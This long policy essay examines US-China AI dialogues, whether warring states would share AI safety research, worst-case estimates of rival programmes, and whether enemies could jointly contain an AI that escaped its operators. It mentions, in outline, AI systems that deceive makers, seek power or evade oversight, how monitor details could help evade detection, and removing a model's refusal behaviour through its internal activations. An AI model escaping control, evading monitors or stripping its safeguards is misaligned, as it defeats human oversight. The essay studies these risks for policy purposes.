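The longest-running US-China dialogue on AI began in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University brought together experts on AI and national security. It moved online during the pandemic and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The dialogue continued after the Taiwan crisis that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, but it is unclear whether any rounds took place in the weeks after her visit. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, counted 11 rounds by January 2025 but did not date each one.

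The two teams published nothing for the first few years. They exchanged memos on how AI systems fail, partly to show each other that both sides understood the dangers. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained that a country that thinks its rival is careless has a reason to cut corners too. The teams also played through crises caused by accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, tried to write them so nobody could tell which country had made the mistake.

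Work on definitions continued when other subjects became too difficult. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the group working on terms such as "meaningful human control" was trying to agree on wording and also find out why the two countries understood the terms differently. The teams published a joint glossary in August 2024, and project members later wrote proposals for a military AI hotline.

Their best claim to have influenced governments concerns nuclear weapons. The participants agreed that humans should control launch decisions, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The United States had already included the principle in its nuclear policy in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China to do the same, so the idea did not originate in the dialogue. At most, the dialogue helped Chinese experts become comfortable with an American proposal and explain it in Beijing,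 much as Soviet scientists may have done with missile defence.

The participants do not claim to trust each other's governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest and argues that the talks let governments explore ideas with "total deniability". His colleague Ryan Hass described progress as "jagged" and said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua acknowledged that new sanctions made the talks harder to hold.

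The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants called for emergency preparations and for stronger evidence that advanced systems would stay under human control.

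It is hard to show that governments took up these proposals. In May 2024, 27 countries meeting in Seoul agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. The agreement closely resembles the scientists' proposals, but there is no public evidence that their statement led to it, and China did not sign.

Chinese and European experts met four times in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which military AI mistakes a civilian ship for a threat and the countries involved have no standard way to contact each other. The participants recommended sharing information about incidents and technical weaknesses. They also recommended inviting defence and foreign ministry officials as observers, which suggests that governments had not been paying enough attention. No government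 has publicly adopted their proposals.

Access to leaders may be the main difference between these talks and Pugwash. Kahl worked at the Pentagon until 2023, and Tsinghua's centre does research for China's foreign ministry, so the Brookings-Tsinghua group is well connected. But Evangelista questions whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Soviet scientists had. He also points out that American and Chinese experts have many other contacts, which makes any one dialogue less special. AI companies are another difficulty because they control the most capable models and could ignore an understanding that their governments accepted.

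None of these AI dialogues has met during a war between its participants' states. The nearest Cold War example of talks during a war comes from Vietnam. In the summer of 1967, after a Pugwash meeting in Paris, two Frenchmen took Hanoi an American offer to stop bombing North Vietnam in return for talks. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, passed messages between them and Washington. The contact ended that October without an agreement, but it had lasted for months while the bombing continued.

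The intermediaries were citizens of a country that was not fighting. An American professor who met Chinese colleagues during a war over Taiwan would risk prosecution or at least suspicion, and a Chinese professor would probably risk more. If European states stayed out of the war, the Chinese-European group might be easier to keep going than the better-connected American one.

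## Secrecy in wartime: would AI safety research be shared with an enemy?

Unofficial talks can survive a crisis, but the people in them may not be free to say much. Governments at war hide research that could help the enemy, and some AI safety research would. The best model is atomic research, where physicists and officials had to decide what to hide and what to reveal. Their silence about the bomb closely resembles secrecy about what AI can do. The locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a fairly close analogy for safety methods, but the United States revealed them to a Cold War rival it was not fighting.

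### How physicists went silent

News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that fission would lead to a bomb. He wanted laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to keep sending papers to journals, so that authors got the credit, but to delay printing and share the manuscripts privately. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) shows that he nearly succeeded. Leading British physicists promised support, and Columbia University's team held back its results.

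In April 1939, a French team led by Frédéric Joliot refused to join a pact to keep fission research secret. The team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed the credit to win funding. A mistaken press release had also convinced them that the main facts were already leaking in America. Their next paper estimated how many neutrons each split atom releases, and prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments.

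The war changed physicists' minds about secrecy. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed after a senior colleague also asked. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and abandoned it for heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

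That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which withheld the sensitive ones. The government took no part. Breit promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would keep credit for their work despite the delay. Glenn Seaborg's group in California submitted its discovery of plutonium to a journal on similar terms, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*.

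### What the silence gave away

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that American, British and German scientists had published none for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, credits the letter with starting the Soviet programme.

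That account is probably too simple. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* describes how Soviet spies had also reported the British and American projects soon after the German invasion of June 1941. Still, Flyorov's reasoning was sound, and the silence was hardly hidden. TIME reported during the war that American science had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the main physics journal had shrunk.

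A sudden silence about AI would be just as easy to notice, but rivals would learn less from it, because the leading American companies already publish little about how they build their best models. Rivals might learn more if a company that regularly published its safety tests stopped doing so, since they could reasonably suspect that the latest results were alarming or that the government had intervened.

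### Refusing an ally

The United States also kept atomic secrets from Britain, its closest ally. British scientists had shown in 1940 and 1941 that a bomb was feasible and had shared their findings with Washington. By late 1942 the American project was far ahead. Its leaders argued that Britain should receive only what it could use in wartime, partly because they suspected the British of wanting the rest for commercial nuclear power after the war. President Roosevelt approved the restriction that December. He and Winston Churchill restored cooperation in August 1943.

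The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain. Information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power became secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even someone at a private company, unless the government released it. The Act also barred sharing information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were in place. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958.

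If Washington withheld atomic research from Britain while the two were fighting the same enemy, it would be much less willing to give sensitive AI research to China during a war. The British case also shows that governments withhold research for commercial as well as military reasons, and AI companies have more commercial value to protect than physicists did.

### Sharing the locks

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, mainly to weapons it kept in Europe. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. American officials wanted Moscow to adopt something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The Soviet Union did later fit locks of its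 own, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this episode with Washington's refusal in the 1990s to help Chinese weapons experts who asked for help with locks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) draw on Ding's study in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They attribute the earlier success to both sides seeing a clear benefit and to the first locks being simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Modern locks are part of a warhead's electronics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding's findings that sharing such complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

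American and Chinese weapons scientists had little of that trust. Their laboratories began regular exchanges only in the mid-1990s, and the exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. Complexity may not be the whole explanation, because Americans also had less to fear from an unauthorised Chinese launch. China had far fewer weapons than the Soviet Union and was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles.

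Cooperation on guarding nuclear material, which reveals less about weapons, went further. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a Washington non-profit that co-hosted the meeting.

The locks show why a government can often share a safety method in outline but not in detail. The outline is that a weapon should not arm without a code that its crew does not have. A rival's engineers can use that idea to design locks for their own weapons. If they were given details such as where the lock sits in the firing circuit, they could learn how the warhead works, and a thief with the same details could bypass the lock. The details would also improve safety less than the outline, because the rival's weapons are built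 differently. Sharing even the outline of a weapon is dangerous, since Flyorov needed only to know that others were trying to build one.

### Which AI safety research would help a rival?

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work would advance AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They judge that verification methods and shared protocols carry less risk than shared infrastructure and testing. This table applies their questions to five narrower kinds of research, ordered roughly from least to most useful to a rival.

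| Research | How it could help a rival | What could be shared in outline |
|---|---|---|
| General test methods | Little, unless they show how to get the best performance from a model | Test designs, definitions, error rates |
| Monitoring of AI systems | Details show how to avoid detection | Types of failure to watch for |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Uncertain; may help to improve models or remove their safeguards | General methods and tools |
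| Training models to follow instructions | A great deal, in both products and weapons | The goal and known ways it fails |
| Findings about dangerous abilities | A great deal, if they include the method | That the danger exists, and how to defend against it |

Even testing can be sensitive. To learn the worst a model can do, researchers have to draw out its full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is valuable in testing but also makes models perform much better on many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous skill can also serve as a target for someone trying to build a model with that skill. Tests for false or biased answers pose neither problem.

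Monitoring means using software, often another AI model, to watch what an AI system does and flag anything suspicious. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in comparing how well monitors work than in testing the models themselves. But in wartime, a government would probably keep the details of its monitors secret, because an enemy that had stolen or infiltrated one of its AI systems could use them to avoid being caught.

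Interpretability is the hardest area to judge, and Bucknall and colleagues don't rate it. It may be the best way to find out whether a model is deceiving its operators, which both governments would want to know. But a better understanding of how safeguards work also makes them easier to remove. In 2024, researchers stopped open models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single pattern in their internal activity.

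Researchers disagree most over whether safety and performance can be separated. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, treats them as separate streams of research, which would let rivals cooperate on one and compete on the other. That works for tests and for tools that trace AI-generated content, which companies often publish, but not for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Developers adopted this technique partly to make models safer, but it also turned them into products that people wanted to use. An army would value it for its usefulness too, since commanders can't rely on a weapon that misinterprets orders.

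RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) advises that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. Following this advice would rule out some of the most useful exchanges, such as comparing tests for loss of control, but it is probably a good guide to what cooperation would survive a war.

### Law and practice in 2026

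American law gives the government some power to keep private research secret, but much less than it has over atomic energy research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor not to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. In peacetime an order lasts a year and is renewable, and in a war it lasts until a year after the fighting ends. Several thousand orders are in force. The law is weak for AI because it applies to patent applications, and a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never has to file one.

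Ordinary classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls. They would apply to safety research that a company did for the Pentagon, but generally not to research it paid for itself. Congress could extend the secrecy rule for atomic information to AI in an emergency. The rule would then cover research at thousands of companies and universities, much of it already public.

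Companies already withhold a lot of information for commercial reasons, and US accusations that Chinese firms copied American models by training on their output have given them another reason to do so. In 2024 OpenAI began hiding its models' full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. That reasoning could help outside researchers notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't, so hiding it to prevent copying also makes safety research harder.

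China is also tightening its rules. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of which concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies must already register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

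The draft would not ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models online. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had argued in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft fits that view, since it lets releases continue but gives officials a way to stop them.

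Open weights matter for safety because developers can share them across borders without talks between governments. An American researcher can download a Chinese model and examine its internal workings, which is impossible through a website. If Beijing refused registrations in a crisis, that access would end for new models. The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Defenders use vulnerability tools too, so the controls would withhold some safety technology as well as tools for attack.

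The clearest recent case of withholding came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, but they did publish the remedy, which is to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics.

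The two companies separated outline from detail much as McNaughton did. Anyone, including a Chinese bank, can act on the warning without knowing how the attack works. But every capable laboratory also learned from the announcement that there is something to find, which is roughly what Flyorov learned from the journals. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the government were also trying to calm fears, because conflicting warnings had already unsettled markets that week.

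In a war, Washington would have a strong reason to delay sharing even the outline. A government that knows of a flaw in widely used encryption may be able to read its enemy's messages until the enemy changes systems. Keeping the flaw secret would help its intelligence agencies but leave its own banks and hospitals exposed to anyone else who found it.

### Publishing or withholding

Those who favour publication can point out that secrecy often gains little time. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that adversaries could make similar discoveries even if legitimate research slowed down. Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. The German error about carbon went uncorrected because the Americans who had the right number kept it secret. That was fortunate because the error delayed a German bomb, but if a Chinese laboratory made a similar error when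 testing whether its model would stay under control, Americans would have good reason to want it corrected.

One argument for withholding safety research is that a government can release a result later but can never take it back. Secrecy about carbon worked for years, and even a few months could matter in a war. Sharing safety methods may also remove a restraint on the enemy, whose generals would hesitate to deploy an AI system they could not control. If American researchers taught them to control it, that might prevent an accident, but it might also help them win a battle.

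Whether a government at war would share safety research depends mostly on whether an accident with the rival's AI would hurt it more than the rival's success. It would almost certainly hide better methods for making models obey orders, because they would help the rival succeed. Instructions for an attack should stay secret in peacetime too. The case for sharing is strongest for tests that reveal whether a system is escaping its operators, because a rogue AI in an enemy's data centre could harm both countries, and knowing about it would not help either side win a battle.

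Officials in wartime would probably be too cautious about sharing safety research with an enemy. Few would want to defend giving the enemy anything technical, and checking each document for hidden military value would take time. The most dependable way to share safety research with a future enemy is therefore to publish it before a war, when nobody needs permission to send it and the other side has time to put it into practice. Neither government could withdraw the published research, though it would gradually go out of date as models changed.

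## Planning for the worst about a rival that cannot be seen

If the United States and China stopped publishing AI research and stopped talking to each other, each would have to guess how advanced the other's programme was. Defence planners usually prepare for the most dangerous programme that fits the evidence rather than the most likely one, because an underestimate could lose a war while an overestimate seems only to waste money. With AI, an overestimate could also reduce safety, since a government that thinks it is behind may test its models less before using them.

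Missing information can also lead to underestimates. American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missiles around 1960 and Iraqi weapons in 2002, but they underestimated Soviet germ weapons for much of the 1970s and 1980s. Counting missiles is fairly similar to counting a rival's data centres, which are also large and hard to hide. Assessing a germ weapons programme is more like judging what happens inside an AI laboratory. Iraq is a looser analogy because it was never a technological rival of the United States.

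### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Its leader, Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Westerners could not visit most of the country, and the CIA had few agents there. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, attributes the scare that followed to this secrecy and boasting, and to biased analysis.

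In August 1960, American agencies had still not identified an operational Soviet launch site for long-range missiles. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted to "insufficient direct evidence" and based their estimates partly on Soviet strategy and factory practice. The CIA's director expected the Soviets to have about 400 launchers in mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 700 and the Army and Navy 200. The Army objected that the lack of sightings was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". But the Army still thought it "prudent to assume", for planning purposes, that the first missiles were already in service.

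The estimates fell quickly once satellites had photographed enough of the country. In 1960 the CIA had predicted 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In early September 1961 the agencies' estimates still ranged from "a few" to 125, the CIA's acting director, Cabell (1961), wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*. Later that month all the agencies except the Air Force agreed on 10 to 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force estimated about 50. Even the lower estimate was probably too high, since historians now think the Soviet Union had about four.

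By then Washington had started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes. Defence secretary McNamara (1967) explained the reasoning in *Mutual Deterrence*: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". The United States then had 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers, and McNamara admitted that it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. But ignorance was not the only cause, since Washington settled on 1,000 after it knew that the gap did not exist.

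Estimates later in the 1960s erred in the other direction. Satellite photographs let analysts count existing launchers but did not show what the Soviets planned to build. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that analysts tended to underestimate future Soviet forces because they did not recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

### Iraq from 1998 to 2003

UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. The inspectors had destroyed most of the weapons they knew about, but Iraq had not proved its claim to have secretly destroyed the rest. With little new evidence, American analysts assumed that Iraq had used the time to rebuild. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought it was restarting its nuclear programme,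 though the State Department's analysts disagreed.

After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Analysts did so partly because inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear bomb than the CIA had thought, and they did not want to miss a programme again.

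Satellites did not solve the problem, because a photograph of a truck outside a warehouse does not show what is inside. The commission also found that activity at suspected chemical sites may have appeared to rise because satellites were photographing them more often.

The gap in inspections cannot fully explain the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits without finding stockpiles or a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Some American officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found, and others distrusted findings that contradicted four years of assumptions. Today's gaps, such as the missing New START data and Iran's unlocated uranium, could also lead officials to form assumptions that are hard to change.

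### The hidden germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Some of the work took place in closed cities that most maps did not show, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

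In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. A germ weapons plant is hard to detect because from above it looks much like a vaccine factory.

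Soviet biologists were racing against an American biological weapons programme that no longer existed. The United States had ended its offensive work in 1969, but the Soviet weapons scientist Ken Alibek wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the supposed sites in December 1991. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that fear of the Americans catching up had encouraged them to put speed ahead of safety.

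### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

| Sign | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how much compute a country has | Smuggled chips, and how many train new models |
| Power and buildings | Where large data centres are and how fast they grow | What the computers are doing |
| Released models | What those models can do | Whether the developer has stronger ones |
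| Papers | Methods the developer chose to publish | Methods it kept secret |
| Staff | Who is hiring, and in which fields | What people work on once hired |

Outsiders can see very little of a rival's unreleased models, training methods or safety practices. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its operators test a model for a year or a week.

Chinese AI is easier to study than this suggests, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, assesses systems from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Remler argues that Western researchers and regulators have concentrated on American models, leaving an "analytical vacuum" about Chinese ones. He found that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late,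 and he wants it to publish within 72 hours of a release. Washington could fix much of this without Chinese cooperation, at least while the releases continue.

Remler also wants analysts to ask what Chinese systems can do, not how far they trail American ones. That is good advice, since a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous whichever country is ahead, and estimates of the lead depend on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. But his view of how Beijing would use the models rests largely on Communist Party ideology and on laws that require companies to help the state. He may be right, though the Air Force reasoned similarly in 1960, when it argued from Soviet doctrine and history that Moscow must be seeking military superiority.

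Talks could reveal some of what satellites cannot, and Jeannette Chu, the former export control official, supported the AI dialogue partly for this reason. Chow reported that Chu wanted to learn about China's "successes and failures". A meeting can show which accidents worry Chinese officials, which agency is in charge and whether its experts understand the tests they describe. But diplomats can also mislead. Soviet representatives denied the germ programme for years, and some may not have known it existed.

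### How two cautious guesses could cut testing

Suppose two states have equally good AI models. Neither can see the other's unreleased work, and each believes its rival is 0 to 12 months ahead. Each would normally test a new model for nine months before giving it to its army. Planning for the worst, each assumes it is a year behind and cuts testing to three months to make up six months. Both armies get their models six months sooner, so neither state gains on the other, and both use models that have had a third of the usual testing.

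The next round could be worse. Each state sees its rival deploy a model six months earlier than expected and takes this as a sign that the rival really was ahead, when the rival deployed early because it had the same fear. Each might now estimate the other's lead at 6 to 18 months and give up its remaining three months of testing.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, which was attractive as a chance to recover. This finding comes from exploratory analysis of a simple game, so it is only weak evidence about governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which may leave rivals with less information about each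 other.

### Is more visibility safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that the obvious remedy, letting each state see the other's progress, can make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

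A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
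|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing, but a government usually has some idea of its own capability, so the last two columns matter most. When enmity is 1, knowing the rival's capability as well makes disaster more likely, because the teams may find that they are close. If one team leads by 0.1 and takes full precautions, the other could overtake it by being slightly less careful. The leader therefore lowers its safety until the rival no longer finds overtaking worth the risk. That safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, or 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

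A strong team that knows only its own capability can assume that it is probably well ahead and take more care. Weak teams still gamble, but a weak team wins only against another weak team. When enmity is lower, knowing the rival's capability can be reassuring. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take full precautions.

The two states in the invented example are tied, which is the most dangerous position in this model. If they shared information about their progress, they would stop worrying about a 12-month gap that doesn't exist, but each would also learn that a few weeks spent on testing might decide the race.

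Emery-Xu and colleagues change one assumption of the earlier model, in which the highest score always wins. In their model luck also matters, and "decisiveness" measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety improves a team's chances only a little, so close rivals who can see each other's capabilities have little reason to cut it. It is then safer for rivals to see each other's capabilities than to know only their own. In their main example, this reverses when decisiveness rises above about 6, on a scale that starts at 0 for pure luck and has no upper limit.

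They use the missile gap to show the danger of secrecy, since the United States sped up because it wrongly thought it was far behind. They use the space race to show the danger of openness, since the United States hurried to catch up after the public launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the United States sped up in both.

War would probably weaken the reassuring result of both models. Enmity would be close to its maximum, and each government would probably believe that a small lead in AI could decide the war, whether or not that was true. Under those conditions, knowing exactly how close the rival is makes a disaster more likely in both models.

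However, in both models each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint with its own. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can keep adjusting their speed, and restraint can last because each firm expects the other to race if it cheats. If firms can hide new models for a while, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. When the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms race however quickly they can see each other's progress. When the risk is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay is short, and when it is high enough, restraint can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

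Faster detection does not always help, either. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), if news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, neither firm may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, slightly faster news can make matters worse, because each can wait for the other to stop first. Much faster news makes stopping stable again.

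Proof that the other side is still testing its models would probably be more useful to rival governments than a precise ranking of whose models are better. Such proof gives each government a reason to keep testing too, whereas a ranking can show it how little it would take to win. But safety practice is the hardest thing to observe from outside, so a war that ended talks would remove one of the few sources of information about it.

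## Could states at war contain a rogue AI together?

During a war between the United States and China, an AI accident would be most dangerous, and each would know the least about the other's AI. If an AI system escaped its operators and reached computers in both countries, the two governments might have to stop it while their armies were fighting. Enemies have cooperated during open war on prisoners, poison gas, vaccination and grain. Those cases are politically similar because the parties were trying to kill each other at the time, but the negotiators had weeks or months, and a rogue AI might leave only hours.

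### What enemies have done together during wars

In the Second World War the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in neutral Switzerland, sent delegates into prisoner-of-war camps on both sides. Germany and the Western Allies admitted them because each wanted them to visit its own captured soldiers. Food parcels were harder to arrange because Britain was blockading Germany. Britain agreed to the parcels in August 1940 only if the ICRC could show that they did not help the German war effort, according to the ICRC's *El CICR y la Segunda Guerra Mundial* (1998). The ICRC delivered about 90 million parcels, sending them into Germany in sealed railway wagons, collecting receipts from people the prisoners trusted, and making spot checks in the camps.

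The ICRC and neutral governments also arranged for disabled prisoners to go home. Neither army gave up much by agreeing, because these men could not fight again. About 35,000 people returned, half of them war wounded and the rest medical staff and civilians. A planned exchange across the English Channel collapsed in October 1941 when Germany insisted on equal numbers. The first large exchange took place two years later, partly through Gothenburg in neutral Sweden.

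This system failed on the Eastern Front. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners and refused to admit ICRC delegates, so Germany barred the delegates from seeing Soviet prisoners. The memoir *Instead of arms* describes a few early visits before Germany withdrew permission, though the ICRC's history records none. More than three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. Germany was deliberately starving many of them and had its own reasons to keep witnesses out, so the outcome might have been much the same even if the Soviet Union had admitted delegates.

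Nobody mediated the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use in war, but both sides kept large stocks. *Pressing at the Limits* quotes Churchill's announcement in May 1942 that Britain would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself. A year later Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if an enemy used it first, according to War History Online's *Why Wasn’t Poison Gas Used In WWII?*. Restraint protected each side from the other's gas, and it lasted on Europe's battlefields until Germany surrendered.

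The restraint on using gas in the Second World War protected only people whose side could retaliate. Japan used gas in China but not against the Western powers, as The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happened)* points out, and Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps.

Historians disagree about what else held the armies back. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, concludes that motives other than the law mattered in the end. Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* gives most weight to the culture of each country's armed forces. If Legro is right, the precedent is discouraging for AI, because generals who plan their operations with AI would give up far more by switching it off than generals who disliked gas gave up by leaving it in storage.

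Pauses in fighting for vaccination have been short and limited in scope. In El Salvador's civil war, the head of UNICEF, James Grant, proposed one to President Duarte in July 1984, and the Catholic Church carried assurances between the government and the guerrillas. A bishop who took part recalled that each side at first thought a pause would help the other. A detailed briefing on the programme won over guerrilla leaders, who passed it to their field commanders. Both sides then held their fire on three Sundays in early 1985.

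Aust and Goens's *Facilitating safe access to immunizations for children in El Salvador* gives a total of 720,000 vaccinated children. This must count many children again when they returned for later doses, since the 217,000 who came on the first Sunday were already over half of the country's under-fives. UNICEF USA's *Negotiating Ceasefires to Save Children's Lives* puts the number at 250,000 and reports that the truces were repeated every year until the war ended.

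In Sudan in 1995, former US president Jimmy Carter wanted a ceasefire so that health workers could reach southern villages affected by Guinea worm, a parasitic disease. President Omar al-Bashir resisted because he would be giving up a military advantage. He agreed after the rebel leader John Garang did, on condition that nobody used the truce to build up forces, according to Pavey's *Historic Cease-fire Gave Guinea Worm Program the Break It Needed*. Health workers handed out 200,000 water filters and immunised about 100,000 children. The truce was due to last two months but lasted about six before the fighting resumed.

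Gaza's polio campaign in 2024 is the closest of the three cases to containing a rogue AI, because the virus could cross the front line. After tests found poliovirus in Gaza's sewage, the World Health Organization sought pauses in the fighting to vaccinate children, and Israel initially balked. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, argued that the virus could spread to Israel, according to Schwartz's *Israel, UN agree to Gaza pauses for polio vaccinations*. Israel then accepted pauses in one area at a time, while insisting that "this is not a cease-fire". Health workers vaccinated 558,963 children between 1 and 12 September, according to UNICEF's *Around 560 000 children vaccinated in first round of polio campaign* (2024). In the less safe second round, the head of the WHO condemned an attack during one of the pauses, according to Gavi's *Polio is haunting Gaza as vaccination campaign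 resumes*, and the war continued throughout the campaign.

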